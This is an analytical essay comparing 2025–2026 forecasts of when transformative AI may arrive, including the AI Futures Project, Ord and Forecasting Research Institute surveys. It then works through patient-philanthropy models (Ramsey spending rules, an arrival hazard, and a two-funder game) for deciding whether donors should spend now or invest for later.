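# Acting now or later when transformative AI may be decades away

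## How late transformative AI might arrive, and what forecasters say

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. Some expect systems powerful enough to do this in 2027. Others put the midpoint of their estimates around 2050 and see a real chance that no such systems will exist by the end of the century. The date matters to donors, researchers, institutions and individuals who want the change to go well, because some of their options produce results within months, while an endowment or a new academic field may need decades.

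*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers often turned this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets a lower bar. He counts AI as transformative once it could take over the world if its aims were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this point to help with planning, because most projects need to pay off before it and any that mature later face heavy disruption.

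Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, not by its effects on the world. A common definition is a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, though forecasters differ on the details. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; companies then put it into widely used products; and it later begins to affect productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Most published forecasts concern the first stage, while TAI, in Karnofsky's sense, belongs to the third.

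### Why a timeline is a distribution

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date of arrival. It typically rises to a peak and then trails off slowly, since a technology can be very late but cannot arrive before today. The most likely single year may therefore come well before the median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting powerful AI soon. The forecast, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and about a tenth of the probability lay beyond 2050. Anyone who had heard only "2028" or "2030" would have misunderstood the forecast. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier.

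*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Ord's distribution for TAI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, with 10% of the probability on either side. He gives no figure for arrival in 2045 or later, but a lognormal curve fitted to his median and upper bound would put it near 40%.

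He spreads the probability so widely for two reasons. First, informed people from different fields still disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Second, the experts' own distributions are broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, gave very different median dates for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but their distributions still overlapped a good deal. This reasoning is weaker if some groups have predicted AI much better than others.

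### How "long" came to mean 20 years

Forethought's essay cites Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, on how the meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away and wanted to start preparing. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years, or perhaps even this century, and thought it was too early to prepare. Now many defenders of long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

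Surveys and forecasting sites show the same movement. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, follows the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast in 2020 put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, although it had moved two years later over the previous year. In surveys of published AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later.

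A workable division today is short timelines (arrival by about 2027), medium (about 2035) and long (about 2045 or later). Even a long timeline can therefore mean arrival in less than 20 years, which people in the earlier debates Toner describes would have called short.

### The forecasts compared

The early and late ends of the dispute over when transformative AI will arrive were further apart in November 2026 than in the spring. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the early end. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. The specialists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's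 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are at the late end. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with outstanding records in tournaments for forecasting geopolitical events.

| Forecaster | When made | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
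| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | Four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 2026 | TAI: doubled rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI at professional level in all non-physical occupations | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
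| Published AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Same AGI test as the superforecasters | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Published AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, and superforecasters also said 80%. The institute then asked in what year this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the probabilities from the two questions gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so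 the experts' overall chance of AGI passes 50% in the late 2050s. (Medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly, but the error is unlikely to change the overall conclusion.) The same arithmetic gives about a 70% chance that AGI either arrives in 2045 or later or does not arrive this century.

To meet the panel's definition, a system must be on commercial sale, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. That is a high bar, but it requires no more skill than the AI Futures Project's second threshold, which is superiority to top experts. Lifland and colleagues give that threshold about even odds of being met before 2028, while the panel's experts give their own about a 20% chance by 2039. Differences in definition cannot explain most of this gap.

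The panel's experts also answered a question closer to the meaning of TAI. Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale" ranks technologies by their impact on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. That seems inconsistent with the 20% chance of AGI by about the same date. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians, and part from a belief that AI could remake society while still failing the AGI test in some occupations. Either way, it would be a mistake to quote 2050 as this panel's date for transformative AI.

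Wording also affected the published researchers' forecasts. Their median date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than their median for all tasks, even though, as 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks. Some respondents may have been thinking of jobs that would stay with humans for reasons other than skill, such as the priesthood, and others may not have thought hard about the questions.

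The forecast for 2027 rests heavily on one piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used this to derive a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They then extrapolated several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, which reached the threshold in late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which reached it in mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the new speed-up, the median was February 2027.

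Several methods point to the same 18 months or so, which lends the result some support. But the methods overlap, some inputs are employees' impressions of their own productivity, and the central estimate concerns a single company. The group wrote in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought them very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It had not worked out why its earlier model missed the acceleration. Its range for the higher threshold still leaves a 35–65% chance that such AI does not arrive before 2028.

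### How past forecasts have fared

Benjamin Todd, who writes on AI forecasting and sat on the institute's panel, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

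Several forecasts for the end of 2026, by Todd and others, were too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by then on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to manage software tasks of about three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in the spring. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

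The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank by the end of 2027.

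This record is a reason to shift the long forecasts earlier, especially those of superforecasters and academic researchers, who give the longest dates and made some of the worst errors. It also weakens Ord's case for treating the disputing experts as equals. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Apart from misjudging revenue, they were wrong mainly about the first of RAND's three stages, and chiefly about mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Eighteen months of test scores are not enough to determine how long the third stage will take.

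The long forecasts in the table all predate the autumn's evidence. The researchers answered in 2023, the Metaculus forecast was 2033 in February 2026, and the institute closed its survey on 11 May. Ord quotes a Kokotajlo forecast that the November update has replaced. All of these forecasters might give earlier dates if asked again, but how much earlier is a guess.

### Three routes to a late arrival

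The first route is technical. Research could stall, as it has in past "AI winters", and Sarma and colleagues consider another winter plausible. They name a plateau in the technology, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes. AI may also lag on tasks where success is hard to verify, even if it excels where verification is easy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see this gap growing. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. Forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI taking over AI research. The rejections are evidence against AI moving quickly from assisting researchers to replacing them, at least until newer models do better on the same test. They are compatible with METR's estimate, since AI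 can speed up a laboratory that people still direct.

Second, transformative AI could arrive late because people and organisations are slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In their November 2026 essay with Bommasani, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will still set the pace of transformation. For example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They do not treat such bottlenecks as fixed, and want to know whether trials themselves could become quicker.

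A long delay has some historical precedent. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. The same lag after AGI in 2030 would put the transformation between 2050 and 2070. Sarma and colleagues, who cite the case, doubt that it applies neatly to AI, because software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption. They add that dangerous abilities can do harm before anyone deploys them widely, so the danger could precede the transformation.

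The third possible cause of a late arrival is a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown, but its forecasters want one. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. They would ideally like the whole industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement, the subject of the group's "AI 2040" plan. So someone who believes TAI is technically close can still have reason to prepare for a late arrival.

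The reason for the delay affects what planners will face. If technical progress stalls, people who warned about AI may lose credibility, a danger Ord raises for any world in which years pass without transformation. If society is the bottleneck, powerful systems will be in use throughout the wait. A negotiated slowdown depends partly on what people do now, and it could end abruptly if a government left the agreement. In every case, the longer the wait, the more the world will have changed by the time transformative AI arrives. Ord notes that by 2035 other companies may lead the field and China may have overtaken the West in chips.

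Planners cannot count on waiting for the date to become clear, since the uncertainty will probably last until TAI is already arriving. Ord advises giving early arrival some extra weight as a hedge, but still sees a place for projects that take years. Donors and researchers have to decide how to sort the possible uses of their money and time. Some work, such as making the next few models safe or arguing for a pause, loses most of its value if TAI comes in 2027, and has to happen now or not at all. Invested funds, skills, research fields and institutions are worth building up, though they may mature too late. Other choices, such as which companies or governments to try to influence in the 2040s, are better left for later because they depend on facts that nobody has yet.

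## When investing to spend later does more good than spending now

A donor who invests $1,000 at 5% a year will have about $131,500 after 100 years and $17 million after 200. This arithmetic is the starting point of patient philanthropy, which means investing money meant for doing good to spend a larger sum much later. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed its best-known advocate, Phil Trammell, an economics researcher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Trammell pointed out that American shares had returned more than 7% a year after inflation for a century, enough to double money roughly every decade and multiply it about a thousandfold overall.

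Invested money grows much less over the periods that matter for transformative AI. At 5% a year, it grows 1.3-fold in five years, 2.7-fold in 20 and sevenfold in 40.

A dollar may do less good later than it does today, so a larger fund won't necessarily do more good. Waiting does more good only if the annual return exceeds the annual rise in the cost of doing good plus the annual risk of losing the money.

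### What the return has to beat

Cash gifts to very poor people are the easiest case to quantify. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* assumes logarithmic utility, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The cost of doing a given amount of good therefore rises at the same rate as the recipients' incomes. Over the past 35 years, the income below which the poorest tenth of humanity lives rose by 2.62% a year after inflation. Global shares have returned about 5.2% a year over 125 years. If the donor faces a 1% annual risk of losing everything, the return falls to about 4.2%, which is still higher than the growth in incomes, so waiting does more good.

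Investing to spend later does more good than spending now, but by far less than the fund's growth suggests. At a 5.2% annual return, money grows about 159-fold in a century. The expected good it does grows only 4.4-fold, because later recipients have higher incomes and the money may be lost. Over 20 years, the expected good grows by about a third.

Modest changes to the assumptions remove even that. Economists use the symbol η for how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income or spending rises, and logarithmic utility is the case η = 1. If η is 1.59, a value the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses, the cost of doing good rises by 1.59 × 2.62%, or about 4.2% a year, which cancels the entire return left after the risk of loss. The choice of investments also matters. Irlam (2017), in *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, expected an average real return of only 2.9% from a portfolio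 of 60% shares and 40% bonds. With a 1% risk of loss, that is too little to keep up with the growth in poor people's incomes.

If the goal is to save lives, spending now may do more good than investing. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor with $10 billion, which would save about 1.8 million people today at $5,500 per life. After a century at 7%, the money would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save fewer than 1.2 million people. Those figures imply that the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the fund grows. Bouchard admits that the result depends heavily on guesses about economic growth in Africa.

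Donors can also do more good per dollar later because they learn more about what works. Irlam's model includes a gain from better knowledge that starts at 30% a year and halves every five years, so it has mostly run out after 15 years. In the early years, this gain is larger than the return on any ordinary investment. But Irlam got the 30% by extrapolating from the first decade or so of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A new field is likely to make its easiest discoveries first, so the estimate may be too high.

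Nobody has a comparable price series for reducing the risks of AI, but Irlam suggests a plausible shape for one. Very early, money achieves little because nobody knows what to fund, so later money is worth more. The cost of a given result then starts to rise, slowly at first and then faster, until the problem is too big for money to make much difference. A donor too small to affect the whole field should keep investing until the cost is rising as fast as their investments, and then give everything, though it is hard to know when that point has come.

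### Why interest rates may favour patient donors

Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, gives a general reason to expect investment returns to outpace the rising cost of doing good. RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference", the rate at which people care less about a benefit only because it comes later. Suppose the market interest rate is 7%. If investors were perfectly patient, the rate would settle there only if the cost of a unit of welfare were rising by 7% a year. Trammell argues that people are in fact impatient. If they discount their own future welfare by 2% a year, the rate can settle at 7% while the cost of welfare rises by only 5%. A donor without that impatience can then buy about 2% more welfare by waiting a year, and the advantage compounds for as long as investors remain impatient.

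In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell uses land as an example, saying that a 100-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright. Someone who buys a plot and immediately leases it out for a century therefore gets the use of it after that for about a tenth of the purchase price.

The cost of doing good can still rise faster than interest rates for a while. In the 1960s, donors could save lives very cheaply by paying for childhood vaccinations or iodine in salt, but they have since used up most of those opportunities. Trammell argues that the cost cannot keep rising faster than interest rates on average over a long future. A donor can always give money to ordinary investors for their own use, and the cost of doing good that way rises by only 5% a year in his example. Investing first and then making even this very inefficient gift would eventually do more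 good than helping the poorest people alive today. On the assumptions he gave in the interview, this would take about 279 years, although the recipients would by then be 250 times richer than investors are now.

The argument's weakest point is the claim that investors are impatient at all. Part of a 7% return on shares compensates investors for risk, which Trammell leaves out of his examples. Financial advisers ask clients how much risk they can bear, but rarely how impatient they are. Some economists think apparent impatience is mostly a response to uncertainty about future payoffs. Trammell considers this the most likely way for the argument to fail, though he thinks the evidence, including studies of retirement saving, favours real impatience. If he is wrong, the donor doesn't earn the extra 2%.

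Bouchard also objects that a foundation has no business overruling poor people who would rather spend money now. If a donor gives them $10 billion today and they invest it at 7%, they or their heirs will have $8.68 trillion in a century, the same amount a patient foundation would have had. If they spend it instead, they presumably prefer to. Trammell replied that his case rests on people caring too little about their own later years or about their descendants, so a donor who wants what is best for all of them should be more patient than they are. The two disagree about whether a donor should follow the wishes of people alive now or maximise the welfare of those people and their descendants.

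*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, though this also depends on how other funders behave. The interest-rate argument is less conclusive, however, for a donor concerned with AI. In 2018 Trammell limited it to spending that raises welfare at the time the money is spent, and said that it did not cover research or work against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. The long-run guarantee is also of little use to someone who expects TAI in 20 years. The cost of influencing its arrival could rise faster than any investment throughout that period, and there may not be enough time afterwards for the long-run average to hold.

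### How much a lone donor should spend each year

A donor too small to affect the field can spend everything in the best year. A donor who pays for most of the work on a problem has to spread the spending over time, because the first million dollars in any year will do more good than the hundredth. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a saver should do this, and *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (Dickens 2020) applies his result to a philanthropist who is the only funder of a cause, or to a group of funders who act as one.

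The rule uses three numbers. The fund earns a return of r a year. The discount rate δ is how much less weight the donor gives to spending for each year it is delayed. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", but a donor who agrees still needs a positive δ, because humanity may die out, a government may seize the fund, or its trustees may abandon its purpose. The examples below use 0.5%, Trammell's very tentative figure for the yearly risk of seizure or abandonment in institutions built to last. The third number, η, now measures how quickly returns diminish as yearly spending on the cause rises. When spending doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good at η = 1, a quarter as much at η = 2 and about 70% as much at η = 0.5.

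The derivation takes two steps. On the best schedule, the donor cannot gain by moving a dollar from one year to the next. A dollar held back grows by r. Its value falls by δ because of the delay. If yearly spending is growing at a rate g, its value falls by a further ηg, since it will join a larger pile of spending and do less good there. The gain and the losses must balance:

r = δ + ηg, and therefore g = (r − δ)/η.

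Now suppose that the donor spends a fixed share s of the fund every year. What remains grows at r − s, and yearly spending grows at the same rate, so g = r − s. Putting the two expressions for g together gives

s = r − (r − δ)/η = (rη − r + δ)/η.

A donor who began by spending a smaller share and then followed the same growth path would never spend all of the money, while one who began with a larger share would run out.

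With r = 5% and δ = 0.5%, the best share of the fund to spend each year is 0.5% at η = 1 and 2.75% at η = 2. A $10 million fund would therefore spend $50,000 in its first year at η = 1 and $275,000 at η = 2. The fund grows by 4.5% a year at η = 1, compared with 2.25% at η = 2, but its yearly spending takes about 76 years to catch up. Under most forecasts, TAI would arrive well before then.

At η = 1, the share equals δ regardless of the return. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also increases later spending, so an extra dollar does proportionally less good then, and the two effects cancel. When η is above 1, the second effect is stronger, so the donor at η = 2 spends more today even though the return is ten times the discount rate.

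If doing good becomes more expensive every year, r should be the return minus that increase. With costs rising by 2% a year, the donor with η = 2 would use r = 3% and spend 1.75%. The share falls because the fund will buy less work in the future, so the donor has to save more of it. The donor with η = 1 would still spend 0.5%.

The rule can still hold when real returns are uncertain. Robert Merton showed in 1969 that the best spending rate is still constant when returns vary randomly in a standard way, provided the discount rate meets certain conditions (Satchell and Thorp 2008). But uncertainty makes the average outcome a poor guide to what a donor will probably have. In Irlam's model, shares return 6.5% a year on average, but the typical long-run growth rate is only 4.3%. After 44 years, the average fund is 2.5 times as large as the median one because a few funds with very high returns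 pull the average up.

Irlam also worked out the best giving schedule for an individual rather than a perpetual fund. A 25-year-old with $200,000 to give, a discount rate of 3% and η = 2 should let the money grow and raise donations gradually until their seventies. Raising the discount rate to 10% shifts the donations to much earlier in life. The best schedule did between 19% and 29% more good than giving a steady amount, depending on the cause. For ordinary causes, then, a donor who gets the timing somewhat wrong does moderately less good, but the loss is greater for a cause with a deadline.

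### When the formula says never to spend

At η = 0.5, with the same return and discount rate, the formula tells the donor to spend −4% of the fund each year, which is impossible. By the first step of the derivation, the donor would want spending to grow by (5% − 0.5%)/0.5, or 9% a year, which a fund earning 5% cannot sustain.

Waiting always looks better in this case. If the donor postpones an entire spending plan by a year, the fund grows by 5%, so every payment can be 5% larger. With η = 0.5, these larger payments do about 2.5% more good, while discounting for the delay reduces their value by 0.5%. Postponing therefore makes the plan about 2% better, and the same is true every year after that. But a donor who always postpones never does any good. In general, a best schedule exists only if the discount rate δ is greater than (1 − η) × r, which is 2.5% here. At η = 1 any positive δ is enough,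 and at η = 2 the donor needs no discounting.

Philosophers knew of this problem before the term "patient philanthropy" existed. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, describes altruists who face an endless series of options, each better than the last, with no best one. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* gives the modern version, in which a donor tells trustees to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible, and the trustees never find a reason to stop.

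A fund that earns 20% a year and gives away 5% keeps growing while doing some good. But a fund that gives away 4% will eventually have done more, and one that gives away 3% will later overtake that. Every smaller share does more in the end, except zero, which achieves nothing. There is therefore no best share to give away, just as there is no largest number, and the mathematics doesn't imply that the fund should never spend.

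Some critics deny that the situation could arise. One reply to the essay points out that investment returns and the cost of helping people both roughly follow economic growth, so neither waiting nor giving has a permanent advantage. Trammell's argument about impatience is an answer to this objection, since it gives a reason for returns to stay ahead of that cost. But he too thinks the chance to invest on such good terms must end. The fund might grow so large that it runs out of profitable investments, or a government might be about to take it. If only the end of the world would end that chance, he accepts the strange conclusion that the donor should invest until the last day and then give everything away at once.

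That plan requires knowing which day is the last. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, argues that people who weigh all generations equally could never get trapped in endless saving. Their real problem is that they cannot work out from their principle how much to save unless they can foresee the end of the world. Rendall thinks discounting is a defensible response if it comes with a rule against risking catastrophe.

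Donors who care only about people alive when they make the decision can end up postponing their gift again and again. In the essay's example, a donor in 2017 plans to invest for 50 years and then help the people from 2017 who are still living. By 2067 the donor also cares about the many people born since, and the same reasoning favours investing for another 50 years. If the donor keeps delaying, the gift eventually helps nobody who was alive in 2017. The donor could make a binding commitment to spend in 2067, but would regret it by then.

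For a real fund, the most convincing resolution is that η rises above 0.5 as the fund grows. Returns may diminish slowly while the fund is small compared with the problem. After enough growth, it will have paid for all the good projects and most of the mediocre ones, and the value of further money will fall steeply. The formula ignores this because it assumes a constant η from thousands of dollars to more than the whole world economy. A negative answer is a sign that the fund should grow for now, and that the donor needs a better model of what happens when it is large.

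### Adding the chance that TAI arrives

Some donors want to affect how TAI arrives, for example by funding safety research or work on an international agreement. If their money will have no use once TAI arrives, each year brings an extra chance that the fund loses all its value. This chance is the arrival hazard, the probability that TAI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, and the donor adds it to δ.

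If the hazard is the same every year, a median date T years away implies a hazard of about 0.693/T, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The table adds this hazard to the 0.5% discount rate and keeps the return at 5%. All the figures are continuous yearly rates.

| Median arrival | Arrival hazard | Total δ | Best share at η = 0.5 | Best share at η = 1 | Best share at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
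| No TAI | 0 | 0.5% | No best schedule | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 2.2% | No best schedule | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 14.4% | 23.7% | 14.4% | 9.7% |

At η = 1, a donor who expects TAI in about five years should spend more than six times as fast as one who expects it in about 40. The difference is smaller when returns diminish more steeply (η = 2), because the donor loses too much by concentrating the spending in a few years. With a median of 40 years and η = 0.5, the paradox remains. Waiting still looks better, because a 1.7% annual chance of losing everything is too small to outweigh the gains from investing.

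Even on the fast schedule, with a median of five years and η = 1, the fund shrinks by only about 9% a year, so the donor still holds 63% of the original sum after five years. There is an even chance that TAI will have arrived by then and made that money useless. With a median of 40 years, the fund will have tripled by the median date, so even more could be wasted. The rule allows this risk because the same reserve does a lot of good if TAI is late.

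Estimates of the hazard have changed quickly. In 2020, Dickens derived a hazard of about 3% a year from a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2043. Metaculus's more recent median of 2033 implies roughly 10%. (Dickens's figures for older expert surveys are too low. A 50% chance over the 37 years from 2013 to 2050 implies about 1.9% a year, but the essay gives 1.11%.) Ord's median, 12 years from now, implies a hazard of 5.8% and a best share of 6.3% at η = 1.

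However, a constant hazard fits Ord's forecast poorly. With a median of 12 years, it implies only a 10% chance that TAI takes more than 40 years, whereas Ord gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 100. In most published forecasts, the hazard rises and then falls, and the best spending rate changes with it.

The larger assumption is that money becomes useless after AGI. Dickens counts AGI as a reason to discount only if it leads to extinction or to such abundance that money no longer matters. In outcomes between these, people still use money to improve the world, and Dickens thinks an advanced AI could probably put a fund's resources to good use. If money were certain to stay as useful, δ would no longer include the hazard, and the donor at η = 1 would go back to spending 0.5% a year.

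Suppose instead that TAI is equally likely to make money useless or leave it useful. At η = 1, the best share is 1 divided by the number of years of useful spending the donor can expect, after discounting. With no danger from TAI, that number is 200 and the best share is 0.5%. If TAI is certain to make money useless and its median arrival is in 20 years, the number is about 25 and the best share is 4.0%. An even chance of each gives the average, about 113 years, and a best share of 0.9%. Halving the hazard would give the wrong answer because it treats TAI as a danger that returns every year. If money is still useful after TAI arrives, that danger is over.

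On these assumptions, TAI's arrival date now hardly affects the best share of the fund to spend each year, which is just under 1% if the median arrival time is five years away and about 0.8% if it is 40. A donor who would otherwise spend 14.4% a year should apparently spend a fifteenth of that, only because the fund has a 50% chance of surviving TAI and remaining as useful as before.

Few donors concerned with AI should take that result at face value, because it assumes that spending opportunities would be as good after TAI as before it, and would stay that good for centuries. A foundation that exists to relieve suffering might reasonably hope for this. But a foundation that exists to make the arrival of TAI go well could no longer pursue that aim once TAI had arrived. It should plan its spending as if its money will be useless from that date, even if the money could still buy other things.

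## How other donors' plans change the best time to spend

The spending rule for a lone donor assumes that nobody else will ever pay for the same work. Most causes have several funders, some more patient than others, and the best plan for each depends on what the rest will do. A donor has a reason to wait if the others will soon run out of money, and a reason to give before they do if they are about to add far more money than the cause has now.

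### A patient and an impatient funder

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studied two funders of one public good, meaning work that both value no matter who pays for it, such as research on preventing pandemics. Each has a fixed budget that earns interest until it is spent. The value both get at any moment depends only on their combined spending, with diminishing returns, and the funders differ only in their discount rates.

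Suppose a patient funder and an impatient funder each have $10 million and earn a 5% return, with η = 1. The patient funder's discount rate is 0.5% and the impatient funder's is 5%. If each were the only funder, the impatient one would spend $500,000 a year indefinitely, and the patient one would start at $50,000 a year and increase its spending by 4.5% annually.

When both are giving, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a changeover date and the patient funder pays for everything after it. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither wants to change plans given what the other is doing. While the impatient funder keeps total spending flat, a dollar that the patient funder holds for a year grows by 5% and loses only 0.5% to discounting, so the patient funder gains by waiting. The impatient funder has no reason to keep money for later. After the changeover, a dollar it had held back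 would still earn 5% a year, but it would lose 5% to discounting and do less good as total spending rose.

Total spending cannot jump at the changeover, because one of the funders would then gain by moving money across it. This fixes the date. Call the flat level of spending X and the wait T years. The impatient funder's budget has to last exactly until then, and the patient funder has to start at the same level:

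X × (1 − e^(−0.05T))/0.05 = $10 million

X = 0.5% × $10 million × e^(0.05T)

The solution is T = 48 years and X = $550,000. By then the patient fund has grown elevenfold to $110 million, and 0.5% of that is $550,000. If returns diminish faster, with η = 2, the wait is only 21 years.

Trammell gave similar rough figures in a reply under Pablo's forum post *Phil Trammell* (2020). For a narrow cause with two funders of equal size, the patient one should start spending after about 50 years. A patient fund that aims to raise human consumption in general should wait until it owns a large fraction of the world's wealth, which might take a thousand years. He thought the fund would probably never get that far, but that waiting still had the highest expected value.

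### Who commits first

In this example, the impatient funder spends $550,000 a year, $50,000 more than it would alone, because the other funder will fund work in the later years. How much it can exploit this depends on which funder plans first.

If both funders commit at the same time, the outcome above is the only equilibrium, and it is inefficient, meaning that some other pair of plans would suit both better. The years around the changeover get too little money. Suppose the impatient funder moved $1,000 from its first year to year 48. The money would grow elevenfold, but the funder values each dollar spent that late at about an eleventh as much, so it would lose almost nothing. The patient funder discounts spending in year 48 by only about a fifth, so it would value the larger sum more than eight times as highly as $1,000 spent at the start. In return, the patient funder could bring forward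 money meant for later decades. Neither funder makes its move alone, because the benefit would go to the other.

If the impatient funder can commit first, its best plan is to spend about $623,000 a year until its money runs out after 32 years. Spending then drops to $253,000 a year, because the patient fund has had less time to grow. The impatient funder accepts the drop because it cares little about years that distant and knows that the patient funder will not abandon the cause. It gains as much as if spending were 4% higher in every year, while the patient funder loses the equivalent of 7%. This game also has only one equilibrium, and it is inefficient.

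In Trammell's most realistic version, neither funder commits, and each decides at every moment what to spend based on what both have contributed so far. This game has many equilibria, some efficient and some not. The funders can reach an efficient one by following a shared plan that each will abandon if the other does, because a funder who overspends gains very little before the other reacts. The impatient funder is still better off than when both commit at once. Real foundations learn about one another's spending months late and know little about one another's plans, so they would probably need an explicit agreement to reach an efficient outcome.

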